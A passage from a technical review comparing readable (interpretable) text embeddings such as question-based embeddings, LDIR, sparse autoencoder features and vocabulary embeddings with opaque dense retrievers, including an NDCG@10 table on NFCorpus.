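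The small networks take only a text's dense embedding as input, so their outputs may reflect what is typical of similar texts. The same may be true of the networks behind Xetrieval's auxiliary views. Each dimension has a readable name, but a network that nobody has explained computes its value from an opaque embedding.

Wrong answers don't necessarily reduce accuracy on the task by much. Benara and colleagues trained one small model to replace the many language-model calls, and it gave the same answer 88.5% of the time. Predictions of brain activity based on its answers were almost as good, with an average correlation of 0.111 instead of 0.114. With hundreds of questions, errors on a few have little effect on the prediction.

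A threshold that improves retrieval accuracy can also make more of the answers wrong. At $\tau=0.3$, where Oda and colleagues' embeddings performed best, a question counts as yes even if the network assigns yes a probability of only 31%. That weak signal can still help match two texts on the same subject. But Oda and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the model may output yes where a person would answer no. They examined only a sample of their questions by hand and call for a fuller human evaluation.

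### Whether the cost is necessary

One argument that readable embeddings must lose some retrieval accuracy is that they use only a few dimensions at a time, while dense embeddings use every coordinate to represent many things at once. But there are more than $10^{100}$ ways to choose 32 active features from 24,576, far more than enough to give every web passage its own pattern. Any loss of accuracy therefore can't come simply from a shortage of combinations.

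The scores are more likely to limit accuracy. A query and a passage share only some of their active features, so the score depends on a few products. Weak activations that could have separated two similar passages are set to zero. This would explain why Park and colleagues' rebuilt embeddings kept almost all of SimLM's recall but ranked the relevant passages lower.

LDIR provides a better-controlled test of what is lost by dropping weak values. Reducing its 500 numbers to 25 ones and 475 zeros, with the same anchors and encoder, lowered the similarity score from 82.8 to 75.9. Wang and colleagues also tried to make the dimensions more specific by measuring similarity to the anchors separately for grammar, meaning, sentiment and logical inference. This version averaged 61.4 on three similarity datasets, compared with 81.4 for ordinary LDIR. That comparison is less controlled because the more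 specific version used different encoders, each trained on a narrow task.

The main evidence that readable dimensions don't necessarily reduce retrieval accuracy is that some sparse models match or beat dense ones. VDR, for example, beat a comparable dense retriever on BEIR. BGE lost almost no accuracy with 256 features and no labels. LDIR slightly outperformed SBERT, one of its encoders, on clustering (39.4 against 38.9), though it did worse on some individual datasets.

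A sparse model can match a dense one without having readable dimensions. Kim and colleagues' model retrieved almost as well when its output words started from random numbers. The accuracy lost by making the words meaningful can be measured only by comparing two sparse models that differ in little else. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with image captions, most of the loss came from switching to a sparse vocabulary embedding, and controlling expansion to keep the words sensible reduced accuracy relatively little.

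On this evidence, the loss in retrieval accuracy from making dimensions readable depends on the encoder, the task and how few dimensions a person is willing to read.

### Readable and opaque retrievers in 2026

Both families have results on NFCorpus, a collection of nutrition and medical articles. The SAE results below come from models trained on CURE with a loss that uses no labels.

| Embedding | NDCG@10 on NFCorpus |
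|---|---|
| Gemini, original | 42.2 |
| UAE, original | 38.7 |
| BGE, original | 38.2 |
| Gemini, SAE with 256 features | 37.9 |
| BGE, SAE with 256 features | 36.6 |
| BGE, SAE with 64 features | 33.0 |
| Gemini, SAE with 64 features | 32.9 |
| BM25 | 32.1 |
| LDIR on UAE, 500 anchors | 24.7 |
| Oda and colleagues' questions on UAE, level 4 | 8.4 |

Fixing the names in advance lowered retrieval accuracy far more here than finding features afterwards. The 64-feature codes scored more than 24 points higher than the questions. The SAEs had the advantage of training on medical texts, while the questions and anchors came from a general collection, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

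Gemini's advantage over BGE also disappeared on this dataset when both had only 64 features. But a readable code from a strong encoder can still beat an opaque embedding from a weaker one. Across the five collections outside CURE, the 64-feature Gemini code averaged 42.8, while BGE's original embedding averaged 36.6.

The strongest opaque encoders in these comparisons date from 2022 to 2025, so the results don't show how far readable embeddings trail the best retrievers of late 2026. Question embeddings are probably further behind than the table suggests, since they already score below BM25. SAEs can be trained on newer encoders, including proprietary ones like Gemini that give users only the final embedding. But if newer encoders behave like Gemini, the SAE codes will need more active features to keep the improvement, so a person will have more to read.

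Vocabulary embeddings have improved the most. SPARSEUP-v2, from 2026, beats VDR by more than 12 points on BEIR, but its developers find its words less clean than SPLADE-v3's. The higher accuracy may therefore have come with some loss of readability, which NDCG@10 can't measure.
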